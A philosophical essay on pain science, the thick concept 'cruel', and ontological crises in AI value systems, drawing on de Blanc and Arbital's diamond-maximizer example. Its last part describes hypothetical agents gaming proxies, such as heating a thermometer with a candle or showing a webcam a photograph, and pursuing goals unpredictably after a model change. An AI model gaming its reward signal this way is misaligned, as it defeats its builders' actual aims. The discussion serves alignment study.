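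A person's report of pain is still not the pain itself. People lie about their pain, play it down and forget it, so a scan could in principle be evidence against what someone says, but the evidence would be weak. Suppose an insurer scans 1,000 people who claim to be in pain, of whom 900 are honest, and the test works as well on them as it did for heat and warmth in the third study. It would find no pain in 78 of the 100 pretenders, but also in 135 of the honest claimants. If the insurer accused everyone in these two groups of lying, nearly two thirds of the accused would be telling the truth. Raja and colleagues cite the consensus of an earlier IASP task force, published in 2017, that brain imaging can help explain pain but is not a replacement for a person's own report.

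Newborns cannot report pain, so even weak evidence of it is useful. *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* (Duff, Moultrie and colleagues, 2020) applied the adult signatures to newborns. A strong response is some evidence of pain, alongside crying and grimacing. But the signatures' weights came from adults who could say what they felt, and nobody can check in the same way what the pattern means in a brain that is still developing.

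Making a low signature response the aim of treatment would be a worse mistake. Remifentanil lowers the response and relieves pain. But because fMRI tracks blood oxygen, a drug that stopped blood vessels from reacting to active neurons would also lower the response, and the patient would feel no better. If a clinic paid its doctors for lowering the response, they would have reason to use this drug and to stop teaching patients the mental techniques that help them.

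Doctors can make the same mistake with reports and behaviour. In the 1940s some anaesthetists wondered whether curare, which paralyses the muscles, also dulled pain. The American anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him completely with its active ingredient. He couldn't complain or wince while the drug lasted, but afterwards he said he had been awake throughout and could still feel pain.

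### Dennett's inconsistent concept

Painkillers can also separate things that usually go together. Some patients on morphine say that the pain is still there but they no longer mind it. Dennett (1978), in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, used such cases to argue that the everyday concept of pain is incoherent. Three claims are enough to show the problem:

1. Anyone who sincerely believes she is in pain is in pain.
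2. Pain is awful in itself for whoever has it.
3. Some patients on morphine sincerely believe they are in pain and don't find it awful.

If patients who report pain that isn't awful are right, then not all pain is awful. If all pain is awful, they are mistaken about whether they are in pain. Dennett thought that the ordinary meaning of "pain" requires both that pain is awful and that people can't be mistaken about being in it. Since experience suggests that patients do make such reports, one of these claims must be false, and nothing could be a pain in quite the ordinary sense, whether in a computer or a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another tension in the concept. People treat a pain both as something in a part of the body and as an experience. We say that there is a pain in a finger, but if the finger is in a glove, we don't say that there is a pain in the glove.

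People can keep a concept after giving up something that once seemed essential to it. Atoms were by definition indivisible, and when physicists split them they kept the word and changed the definition. People could likewise say that pain is normally awful, and that sincere reports of it are nearly always right. This seems the sensible response to the morphine cases, and people could go on using the word almost as they do now.

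The revision has a drawback. Many people trust a patient's word about her pain because they assume she can't be wrong, and they rush to help because they assume her pain must be awful. Anyone who accepts only that patients are "nearly always" right and that pain is "normally" awful has to admit that there may be exceptions, and insurers will want a way to identify them.

### Dropping pain from science

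In *Promiscuous Kinds and Individual Minds*, Corns (2023) proposes that scientists should stop generalising about pain while everyone else carries on as before. She argues that each pain results from its own mixture of genetic, chemical, biological, psychological and social mechanisms, and that none of these is a mechanism for pain. She concludes that scientists will explain and predict more if they generalise about the mechanisms instead. For instance, listening to music often makes people in pain feel better, but it also improves other bad moods, so Corns would replace the claim about pain with a broader one about unpleasant emotion. She would also have brain researchers study attention, emotion and nociception instead of looking for a pain signature.

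Someone who finds a stranger writhing on the ground knows nothing about the mechanisms involved. The best assumption is that the stranger is in pain, because it helps them decide what to ask and what help to fetch. For Corns, a category this useful for explaining and predicting is real, even if no science needs it. She therefore doesn't share the expectation Churchland has about beliefs, that what science can't use will turn out not to exist.

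In *Eliminativism Redux*, Gligorov (2025) replies that if scientists dropped the category of pain, everyday talk would have to drop it too. Everyday talk of pain includes generalisations about what causes it, how people in pain behave and what relieves it. These can be tested just as scientific claims can, so evidence against the category in science also counts against its everyday use. Gligorov would rather keep the category in both, since people already adjust their idea of pain as they learn about the brain. She is right that everyday beliefs about pain can be tested against evidence. But a category can be the best one for one purpose and a poor one for another, as with "weed", which gardeners need but botanists have little use for.

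A better objection is that scientists sometimes need a category to identify what they are trying to explain. Every drought has its own mixture of causes, such as air pressure and sea temperature, but a meteorologist still needs the idea of a drought to identify what those causes explain. Researchers who test a painkiller need the category of pain in the same way. If they measured only unpleasant emotion, a pill that cheered people up but did not relieve their toothache could pass the trial. Corns can answer that treatment is applied science, and she accepts that doctors will always need the word "pain" to understand their patients. That is a large exception, since relief is what most people want from research on pain.

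### Pain that nobody minds

In 1928 the Viennese psychiatrists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who recognised pain but hardly reacted to it, a condition they named pain asymbolia. Marcelo Berthier and his colleagues reported six more cases in 1988, all with damage to the insula, a fold of cortex that also contributes to Wager's signature. The patients could tell painful stimuli from harmless ones, but they didn't pull away properly, and some smiled or laughed during the tests.

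If the sensation were bad in itself, these patients should have been suffering. Aydede (2005), in *Painfulness is not a quale*, concludes from similar cases involving opiates and brain lesions that painfulness isn't one of a pain's sensory qualities. The heat, sharpness and location can all remain when the distress has gone. On his view, a pain hurts because of how it bears on what the person wants.

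The cases don't quite prove this. Someone who lost the ability to taste sourness might still recognise lemonade by its smell and sweetness, but she would be wrong to conclude that it had never tasted sour. Patients with asymbolia may similarly have lost a felt quality that made pain hurt, and recognise pain by the qualities that remain. Wager's signature can't settle the question, because his group's studies didn't separate ratings of a pain's intensity from its unpleasantness, and the two usually rise and fall together. A strong response in one of these patients therefore wouldn't show whether anything hurt.

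The philosopher Colin Klein explains asymbolia differently. Patients with the condition often ignore threats as well, such as a hand raised to strike them, which suggests that they have stopped caring about their bodies in general. They might then feel the same pain as anyone else but lack the concern that makes other people mind it. Klein and Aydede disagree about what pain is, but on either account a complete description of the sensation would leave out something that makes it bad.

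So the person's attitude seems to matter, but it has to be an immediate dislike of the feeling as she has it, rather than her considered opinion of it. A marathon runner may welcome the pain in her legs as a sign that she is trying hard, and it still hurts. A person could have this immediate dislike without any view about whether the pain is worth it, and presumably a hen could too.

Other people's duty to help doesn't explain the badness either. During the debate over the IASP definition, one commentator asked whether a person alone on a desert island would be unable to feel pain. A castaway's toothache is just as bad when nobody is there to help. There can also be a duty to help when the person doesn't mind the pain. A woman with asymbolia who rests her hand on a hot stove may not mind, but anyone nearby ought to pull her hand away because she will need it later. If she doesn't mind the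 pain, she has no similar claim to a painkiller, even if a brain scan shows a high signature response.

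## Cruelty and whether an outsider could learn to recognise it

Causing pain isn't always cruel. A doctor may push a needle into a patient's lower back to test for meningitis, and however much it hurts, nobody calls her cruel. "Cruel" is a thick term, a word that both describes an act and condemns it, whereas a thin term such as "wrong" condemns an act but describes very little of it. Suppose an outsider has every physical description she could ask for but doesn't share our evaluative outlook, so she can't see why anybody minds cruelty. Could she learn to tell which new acts are cruel?

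To someone watching only the needle, these four acts would look the same:

- A doctor who has run out of anaesthetic takes fluid from a patient to test for meningitis.
- A researcher takes fluid without anaesthetic from a volunteer who has agreed to it.
- A doctor with plenty of anaesthetic withholds it because the patient was rude to him.
- An interrogator does the same to a prisoner to make him talk.

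Only the doctor who withholds the anaesthetic and the interrogator are cruel. The next four acts have almost nothing physical in common, yet all of them are cruel:

- A man kicks his dog.
- A girl mimics a classmate's stammer until he cries.
- A family invites everyone in the street to a party except the widow next door, who can hear the music.
- A guard burns a prisoner's letters in front of him, unopened.

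Several of these cases adapt examples by the philosopher Margaret Little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance*, she lists kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party, and contrasts them with the pain of a spinal tap. (Forgetting seems more thoughtless than cruel, so the family here leaves the widow out on purpose.)

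The outsider can tell the needle cases apart fairly easily, because she can describe more than the needle. The volunteer signed a form, the vindictive doctor had anaesthetic in the cupboard, and different things went on in the brains of the people holding the needle. If thoughts are brain processes, as Sellars believed, her descriptions cover even their motives. Nearly all philosophers accept that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some way that can be described without evaluation, a relation they call supervenience. The difference may lie anywhere in the situation, including what happened beforehand.

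### A difference without a pattern

A property can supervene on others without following any pattern that an outsider could learn. Suppose somebody tosses a coin for each of the 11,881,376 possible strings of five letters, records the results in a book, and calls a string "flib" if its toss came up heads. Two strings with the same spelling can't differ in whether they are flib, so being flib supervenes on spelling. But someone who has memorised the first million entries can still only guess whether the next string is flib.

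In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), John McDowell argued that supervenience leaves the same possibility open for value terms. Cruel acts belong together, but perhaps only people who see the point of condemning them can see how. In the central passage, which Väyrynen quotes in *Shapelessness in Context*, McDowell says that however long a list of such acts we make, there may be no way of "grouping just such items together" in non-evaluative terms.

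McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivists, who hold that moral judgements mainly express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than beliefs. Many of them divide "cruel" into a description, which settles what the word applies to, and a negative attitude towards whatever fits the description. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* puts McDowell's argument in two premises. The first is that if the division were right, an outsider could learn the description alone and predict how we would apply the word to new cases. The second is that she couldn't do this while standing completely outside our evaluative perspective. It follows that the division is wrong. Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase "thick concept" in 1985, thought that an anthropologist needn't agree with a community but must at least "grasp imaginatively" why it has such a word, which McDowell's outsider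 can't do.

We can test the second premise by trying to write the description down. "Causing unnecessary suffering on purpose" is a fair first attempt, but it misses the farmer who lets his hens go thirsty because he can't be bothered to fill the trough, and he is surely cruel. The word "unnecessary" is a bigger problem, because the interrogator may have needed the pain to get his answer. We want to say that his purpose didn't justify it, which is the kind of judgement the outsider can't make.

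Failures like this don't prove that no description exists. Philosophers call a value term "shapeless" if the things it applies to share no non-evaluative pattern. Väyrynen finds no direct argument in the literature that value terms are shapeless, and McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against the idea. Väyrynen adds that many non-evaluative terms may be shapeless in a similar way. For example, it may be impossible to say what the pains of hens, newborns and adults have in common without using the concept of pain. Since most cruelty involves suffering, "cruel" might be hard to define in physical terms for that reason alone.

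We can check this by letting the outsider use the words "suffering" and "on purpose". She can now classify the dog, the stammer, the widow and the letters correctly. But to separate the interrogator from the doctor testing for meningitis, she still has to decide which purposes justify inflicting pain, and she doesn't have to decide that to apply the word "pain".

Even if McDowell is right about the outsider, the meaning of "cruel" may still have a descriptive part and an evaluative part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* describes Stephan Burton's proposal that "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". "Cruel" might similarly mean "bad because of the particular way it makes someone suffer". An outsider who couldn't recognise badness then couldn't apply the word, just as McDowell says. His argument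 works only against people who think the descriptive part alone determines what the word applies to.

### Finitely many examples

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, start from how much our moral judgements depend on descriptive information. We hear that someone broke a promise and think he acted wrongly. Then we learn that he did it to save a life, and we change our minds. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first opinion. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, disagrees with the three philosophers but sets out their argument against McDowell's position. Applied to "cruel", it goes roughly like this:

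1. People learn the word from a finite number of examples.
2. They go on to apply it to acts they have never come across before, and they mostly agree.
3. The best explanation is that the examples have something in common that learners pick up, even if they can't say what it is.
4. Moral words apply to acts because of what the acts are like in other respects, so one could in principle describe the common feature without using moral words.

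Children learn "cruel" in this way without much trouble. Nobody could learn "flib" that way, so cruel acts can't be scattered as flib strings are.

Tsu's objections vary in strength. One, which he takes from Jay Garfield, is that a pattern too complicated for anyone to state would be too complicated to learn. But people recognise an old friend's face after twenty years, and English speakers say "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball", usually without being able to state the pattern they are following. Tsu also cites the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins. Perhaps learners remember what typical birds are like rather than a property that all birds share. If so, the pattern they learn is resemblance to a typical case. Jackson and his colleagues had a different sort of pattern in mind, but an outsider could learn this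 one too.

Tsu also uses jade as an example. The name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in chemistry and structure, and people apply it consistently to both. He concludes that consistent use doesn't require a natural similarity. But an outsider could learn "jade" quickly, because it covers only two minerals. She could also learn "cruel" if there were two kinds of cruelty, or even two hundred. She would fail only if the list of kinds were endless and had no order, and then it's hard to see how children could learn the word either.

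### A pattern that includes the people who see it

Tsu has a better objection, which he develops from McDowell. Perhaps cruel acts belong together because of how people with a certain upbringing respond to them. He illustrates this with an elderly man who dances in colourful costumes in front of his aged parents. People brought up in China see this as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such performances and notice what they have in common, yet have no idea why anyone calls them pious.

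The story comes from an old Chinese collection about model children, and in some versions the son dances to stop his parents from feeling old. A foreigner who hears this can begin to guess at new cases, such as whether it would be pious to dye one's grey hair before a visit. The explanation helps her because, unlike McDowell's outsider, she already knows what it is to want to spare someone's feelings.

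But the outsider can also learn from the people who respond to cruelty, since they are part of the physical world and she has complete descriptions of them. If they respond alike, the acts they call cruel all share the property of producing that response, and she can learn to predict it by studying their brains or by watching them for long enough. In the same way, a physicist who has studied human eyes as well as surfaces can group together the reflectances that look pink.

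This doesn't refute McDowell's doubt that one can always find a feature that is there "independently of anyone's value experience being as it is", because a pattern that consists partly in people's responses isn't independent in this sense. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that there is something to learn, but McDowell may be right that nobody could learn it by studying only boots, needles and burning letters. The premise that an outsider couldn't predict our use of the word looks false if she can study us as well as the acts.

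But she learns to predict what people will call cruel, and people can be wrong. In the eighteenth century many people in England enjoyed watching dogs attack a tethered bull. William Hogarth published his prints *The Four Stages of Cruelty* in 1751 partly to stop people tormenting animals, and Parliament banned bull-baiting in 1835. An outsider who had studied the crowds in 1750 would have classified the sport as harmless fun and Hogarth's opinion as an error.

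With a better model of how people think, the outsider might have predicted that English opinion would change. She might also predict that people in some other society will grow callous and stop calling anything cruel. To know that the English corrected a mistake and that the others are about to make one, she would need to know more than what people will say.

### A network of platitudes

In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Jackson proposed a definition that doesn't rely on what people happen to say at present. He defines moral terms all together, by their places in what he calls mature folk morality. This is the set of beliefs that people would reach if they went on testing their present moral beliefs against particular cases and against one another. It would be enormous, but a toy version with three platitudes is enough to show the method:

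1. Cruel acts are wrong.
2. Kind acts are right.
3. No act is both right and wrong.

The next step is to replace each moral word with a letter. The result is the claim that there are four properties, C, W, K and R, such that every act with C has W, every act with K has R, and no act has both W and R. A cruel act is then any act with the property that fills place C. No moral words remain in the definition, so the outsider can read it and search her descriptions for properties that fit.

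She will find too many properties that fit. If she puts kindness in place C, rightness in W, cruelty in K and wrongness in R, all three statements are still true, so she can't use the network to distinguish cruelty from kindness. She can't even use it to distinguish cruelty from being done before noon on a Tuesday, which fits place C if W is being done on a Tuesday, K is being done before noon on a Wednesday and R is being done on a Wednesday.

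Smith had already raised this problem for network definitions in *The Moral Problem* (1994), where he also discussed colours. One platitude about colour is that orange lies between red and yellow. Without the colour words, all that remains is that one thing lies between two others, which is equally true of green, since it lies between blue and yellow. Smith could accept this objection and still argue, alongside Jackson and Pettit, that moral words follow a pattern, because a pattern can exist even if the network fails to identify it.

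Jackson can answer that the real network also connects moral words with descriptions of acts, and with what people tend to do when they judge an act wrong. Suppose we add the platitude "Making someone suffer for fun is cruel." Kindness no longer fits place C, and neither does being done before noon on a Tuesday. But at least three candidates remain:

- making someone suffer for fun
- making someone suffer for fun or through indifference
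- making someone suffer for any purpose that doesn't justify it, or for no purpose at all

All three count the girl who mimics the stammer as cruel. Only the last two count the farmer with the thirsty hens as cruel, and only the last counts the interrogator.

Jackson's answer therefore deals with the swaps, but not obviously with these near misses. Further platitudes would eliminate some of them, and he hopes that people's moral beliefs would eventually converge. If they didn't, two communities might mean different things by "cruel", and then they wouldn't be contradicting each other when one called a farm cruel and the other denied it. It is also unclear which changes count as maturing. The English turned against bull-baiting after argument and reflection, but a society could also argue itself into callousness. Anyone who says only the English matured seems to be making a moral judgement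 of the kind the definition was supposed to replace.

### Keeping the attitude separate

Simon Blackburn, a non-cognitivist, replied to McDowell in 1981 that shapelessness does not threaten his view. The things people find funny may have nothing in common except that people laugh at them. It doesn't follow that being funny is an extra feature of the world that only people with a sense of humour can perceive. A simpler explanation is that people have a complicated tendency to laugh, which many different things set off. Disapproval could work in the same way. If so, the outsider's difficulty in predicting it shows only that the human tendency to disapprove is complicated.

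Blackburn later argued that there are no thick concepts, only loaded words. On this view, a word such as "lewd" has a descriptive meaning, and speakers use it to convey an attitude that isn't part of that meaning. The way people talk provides some evidence for this. Someone can say, "Isolde is chaste, but I have no opinion on whether that's good." "He was cruel, whether or not that's bad" sounds much odder. The difference may be only that people openly disagree about chastity, while nearly everyone condemns cruelty.

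Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that description and evaluation can't always be separated. She thought that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect must accept that it is rude, and that to call it rude is to condemn it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the same reasoning would force anyone who accepts that a dance is an overt sexual display to condemn it as lewd, though many people see nothing wrong with such a dance. Foot could reply that these people only dislike the word, and that the dance is lewd whatever they call it, just as a dried plum is a prune. This reply may save the claim that the dance is lewd, but only by allowing that calling it lewd needn't condemn it.

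Blackburn also thinks that the separation helps people criticise one another. His example is men who call some women "cute". To object, a critic needs to identify what the men are responding to and then say that it's no reason to treat anyone that way. A follower of McDowell could reply that the critic can also reject the whole outlook, as atheists do with "blasphemous". But Blackburn's method allows a more precise complaint, and the same method applies to the crowds at a bull-baiting. They needn't have misunderstood "cruel". As Blackburn puts it in a line that Väyrynen quotes, "bad people moralize badly, but need not be confused".

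McDowell's position is close to what Mario De Caro and David Macarthur named liberal naturalism in 2004. Liberal naturalists accept the findings of the sciences and reject the supernatural, but they deny that everything real must appear in some science. They can say that what the girl did to her classmate really was cruel, even if no scientist ever defines cruelty. People need only an ordinary upbringing to notice it, not a special sense organ.

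Liberal naturalists accept so much as real that they have to explain what they exclude. Seventeenth-century villagers also learned the word "witch" as they grew up, and they often agreed about who was one. Liberal naturalists can reject witches because the word implied that some people kill cattle by cursing them, which is false. But "lewd" implies nothing that conflicts with science, so they need another reason to reject it while keeping "cruel". The obvious reason is that the dance hurts nobody, whereas the boy with the stammer was miserable. Blackburn would give the same reason. He disagrees with liberal naturalists about whether a condemnation reports something real, but they would all point the outsider to the same facts about the boy.

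### Knowing what is cruel and minding it

The girl who mimics the boy's stammer has no trouble recognising cruelty. She chose what would hurt him most, and if a teacher asked her which of two remarks was crueller, she would probably know. But she doesn't treat the cruelty of a remark as a reason not to make it.

In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), McDowell suggests that such a person doesn't see the situation quite as a kind person does, because seeing it properly would be enough to move her. We can use "see" that way, but if the bully and a kind child would classify every new remark alike, they differ in something other than their ability to apply the word "cruel".

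There is some evidence that a person can have one of these abilities without the other. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) asked 109 prisoners which acts on a list would be wrong even if there were no rule against them. Prisoners with higher overall scores for psychopathy, a condition that involves a lack of empathy and remorse, did no worse than the others. The result isn't clear-cut, since some individual traits within the condition were related to performance, and the test was about wrongness, not specifically cruelty. A small child may have the opposite combination. She can be upset when someone hurts the cat, and try to stop it, before she has any word for what is wrong.

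Most people learn to recognise cruelty and to avoid it at the same time. When a toddler pulls the cat's tail, his father says "That's cruel", moves the boy's hand away and asks how he would like it. The outsider could learn from thousands of such scenes which acts people call cruel, but she might still do them.

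## A machine told to make diamonds that discovers new physics

Suppose an engineer could give that outsider a goal as well as her descriptions. He would have to state the goal in terms she already had, and her next discovery might lead her to abandon those terms. De Blanc (2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

De Blanc uses "agent" to mean any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. An agent's ontology is the set of states and things in its model of the world. Its utility function gives each of those states a number, higher for better states, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected number. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its builders can define the goal in terms of how atoms move. If the agent later adopts quantum theory, atoms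 are no longer basic or clearly defined, and its new model may not include them. The utility function then gives no number to any state in the new model.

One possible solution is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since new physics doesn't change the sensors. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way, trying to maximise the numbers it receives on a reward channel. De Blanc rejects this approach because builders care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. A machine that has to keep its thermometer at 20°C could hold it over a candle while the room freezes.

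### Four squares that turn out to be five

De Blanc tests his solution on an agent in a corridor. At first the agent models the corridor as four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it moves against an end wall. It sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function *U* is 1 there and 0 on the other three squares. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares.

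He looks for a map, φ, from the five new squares to the four old ones. The map is probabilistic, so a new square can count as half one old square and half another. The value of a new square, written *U* ∘ φ, is the average of the old squares' values, weighted by those probabilities.

To find φ, de Blanc adds a second map, ψ, from the old squares to the new (he writes it φ⁻¹, though it needn't be a true inverse). He then chooses the two maps so that each model simulates the other as closely as possible. For example, one can predict the effect of moving right from a new square by translating the square into old squares with φ, moving right in the old model, and translating the result back with ψ. This should match the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match.

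He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*). This is zero when the distribution *Q* matches *P*, and it grows when *Q* gives little probability to something that *P* makes likely. A program then searches for the two maps that make this total as small as possible:

Σₓ [ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣψ) ] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ)

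Here *T*ˣ is the table of where action *x* leads from each square, *A* is the table of what the agent sees on each square, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words, because the formula he prints multiplies matrices whose sizes don't fit.)

The program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. This is the best φ from ten runs, and each column gives the probabilities for one new square:

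| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends match the ends, and the new middle square is about half of each old middle square. Since only the old right end had any value, the values of the new squares are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent should walk to the right end, which is what most people would expect. (De Blanc allows that someone might, at a stretch, prefer the square next to it, since the corridor is longer than the agent supposed.)

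The simulation is rather poor in the middle of the corridor because five steps can't be matched exactly to four. Moving right from new square 2 leads to new square 3, but the translated old model gives that only a 28% chance and gives square 4 about 72%.

The right answer about the goal didn't depend on the simulation. The agent can see when it is at the right end, so any map that gives the same observations in both models must match the new right end, and no other square, to the old one. Suppose the goal had instead been to stand on the third of the four squares, beside a charging socket. The same map then gives the new squares the values 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, and the agent goes to square 4. This is correct if the builders had put the socket one square from the right end, but wrong if they had put it at the third square from the left. These were the same place in the old corridor, so the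 builders had no reason to say which they meant.

De Blanc says he wants to start discussion of the subject, and he calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and the calculation becomes impractical when there are many. It doesn't cover agents that get new sensors or motors, or models that divide time differently. He also gives no conditions under which a faithful translation must exist, though later researchers have looked for some.

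### Carbon that isn't basic

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where de Blanc wrote his paper, set out a harder case on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a machine that has to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Yudkowsky chose diamond because it seems easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. He also gives the machine unlimited computing power, so that only the goal can cause trouble.

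Suppose the machine's builders know about atoms but not about nuclei. They write a model in which every atom is a basic object with a type, and carbon is type 6. For each atom, the model lists the atoms bonded to it. A short program can then count the type-6 atoms whose list contains exactly four other type-6 atoms, and the machine chooses the action with the highest expected count.

But the actual world is nuclear and quantum-mechanical. If the machine can consider only worlds made of basic atoms, it has to explain its experimental results with such a world. The simplest candidate is one containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the machine's webcam. The machine will then try to make diamonds in the supposed world outside the simulation, with unpredictable effects on the real one.

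Letting the machine consider nuclear worlds doesn't help if it keeps the old counting program. Say it becomes 99.9999% sure that the world is nuclear. The program finds no basic carbon in such a world, so it counts zero diamonds there whatever the machine does:

expected diamonds = 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × (diamonds if atoms are basic)

Only the second term depends on the action, so the remaining one-in-a-million possibility determines which action the machine chooses. Arbital therefore says that a machine that thinks nuclear worlds are impossible behaves just like one that doesn't care what happens in them.

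A person in this position would use common sense to conclude that a carbon atom had turned out to be a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and that she should count those. Yudkowsky calls this step rebinding and says nobody has even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's map is arguably a candidate, but nobody could compute it for a model of the whole physical world.

The machine could search its new model for something that fits a description of the old object. Arbital suggests looking for six small things of one kind, near six of a second kind and six of a third, joined to four similar things in a tetrahedron. Atoms in a silicon crystal are also joined to four similar atoms in a tetrahedron, so without the numbers the machine might make silicon crystals instead of diamonds. With the numbers, the description fits only carbon-12, which has six neutrons, but about 1.1% of natural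 carbon is carbon-13, which has seven. An atom in an ordinary diamond would count only if it and its four neighbours were all carbon-12, and roughly one atom in twenty would fail.

If the machine instead looked for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, it might not find diamonds, because a lamp and a camera also help cause such pictures, and a jeweller can fake a diamond with glass. A goal defined by the pictures themselves would be worse, since the machine could meet it by putting a photograph in front of its webcam.

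The machine could also ask its programmers, but it would have to find them first. If its builders defined a programmer as something made of basic carbon atoms, the machine will find only quantum fields, and it will have the same problem with "programmer" that it had with "diamond". A commenter on the Arbital page replies that nobody would build a machine like this. The commenter argues that a machine would learn from experience what "programmer" refers to, and could keep using the same method after its model of physics changed. In the commenter's view, people are tempted to write the definition of diamond into the machine by hand because it is so easy to state, but everyone agrees that writing definitions in by hand is a dead end.

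The commenter is right about the programmers. A child who learns that her mother consists of quarks doesn't lose track of her mother. But a machine that learns "diamond" from examples has to apply the word to things unlike any of them, and several rules may fit the examples. Abram Demski's *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) discusses a related approach, in which a weaker model labels examples and a stronger one learns from the labels. An old atomic model could label examples of diamonds for a nuclear one. But if the old model labeled good imitations as diamonds, the new one might learn to pursue imitations as well.

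Such a crisis may come even before the machine discovers new physics. A realistic machine would model an aeroplane in terms of parts like wings when designing it, and would model atoms only when doing chemistry. According to Arbital, it would probably find more efficient ways to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about what they consist of, and each change of representation could break the link to the goal.

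### Love among atoms

Arbital compares the machine to someone who reads Democritus on atoms and the void and can't see where love, free will or even people could fit in. Humans evolved to picture the world as containing things like colours and other people, and their desires evolved to respond to those pictures. Those desires don't respond when someone imagines a swarm of atoms, so if she is told that everything consists of such swarms, she may conclude that nothing in reality is worth loving, much as the old counting program finds no diamonds among protons.

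The reader can put down her book and still be fond of her husband, but the machine has no other program to fall back on. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house, using a model of the world that contains coins, furniture and people. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The robot crashes because its utility function only accepts a list of everyday objects as input. Dai thinks people avoid this because they never really replace their model. They go on dividing the world into themselves, other people and "dumb matter", and they treat pain as if it were a label attached to a person. They use physics for particular purposes, such as building a bridge, without ever deciding which movements of particles are pain.

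Dai admires this arrangement, which amounts to living in the manifest image and consulting the scientific one. He doubts that it would still work if people could make countless copies of themselves or merge into group minds with no clear boundaries, because it would no longer be obvious what the labels apply to.

A reader who replied to *Ontological Crisis in Humans* thinks that our values already apply to the physical world. The world causes each of us to have a certain picture of it, and we value things in the picture. Together, these steps give a function from physical states to values, even if nobody could write it out. This seems right for ordinary cases, but the combined function includes every mistake in the first step. If a robot's camera can't distinguish a coin from a metal washer, the function assigns value to washers even though the robot's owner wanted coins.

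Dai also asks why there has to be a solution. Evolution put our picture of the world together piecemeal, and perhaps any way of translating our values into physics would be too arbitrary to accept. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues against giving up. In its example, people value warmth in the world for its own sake, then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because the world contains only particles, none of which is warm. Or they could conclude that heat is real and consists of moving particles, and go on preferring warm summers to cold winters. Arbital recommends the second response as a default. If something we value turns out to be made of certain parts, we should value those parts, in that arrangement, as we valued the whole.

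It admits that logic doesn't require this, since someone who no longer cares about warmth is just as consistent as someone who values moving particles. It argues only that people who still care about warmth, but are confused about what it is, would do better to end up valuing moving particles. That is reasonable to tell a person, who can consult her feelings before she settles on a theory. The diamond machine has no such feelings, only its counting program, so its builders would have to supply the default themselves, and they would need the missing formula to do it.

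A commenter on that page objects that the heat we feel is basic and that moving particles are only a model of it. Sellars would have had some sympathy, since he thought pink could not consist of anything that isn't pink. But Yudkowsky stipulates that the people in his example want the world to be warm, not merely to feel warm themselves. Moving particles can melt ice and heat a room, so those people have what they wanted. Someone who valued the feeling itself would need an account of sensations, which the default doesn't provide.

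Arbital also considers people who valued warmth under a false theory. Physicists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. If someone had come to believe that caloric made warmth good, she should now start again from the liking for warmth she had before the theory, rather than look for the most similar fluid and value that. Similarly, a person who thought that "good" meant "what God wants" and then stops believing in God can return to the feelings that made the theory attractive.

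Going back can mean losing moral views worth keeping. Arbital points out that Christian belief in equal souls helped people conclude that slavery was wrong. Someone who discarded every moral view that grew out of a belief she now rejects might have to discard that one too. She can keep it if she has come to have other reasons for it, such as Frederick Douglass's argument about responsibility, but then she has done more than go back to her feelings.

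LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* page also uses loss of faith as its standard example of a human crisis. Dai thinks it is a mild one at most, because a world of people and matter is just the believer's world with the number of gods set to zero. He is right that the model changes little, but the effect on the goal may be more serious than that of discovering nuclei. Carbon was still there after physicists learned what it was made of, but a person whose main aim was to please God has nothing to rebind that aim to.

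Many people come through such changes with most of their aims intact. William Gillis suggests in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) that this is because human goals are loose and imperfect. Someone who helped the poor because the Bible told her to may find, if she loses her faith, that she also liked helping them. Loose goals make it less likely that everything a person cares about will depend on a single definition. They don't guarantee a good result, since another believer might find that he had helped only out of fear.

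### Different kinds of crisis

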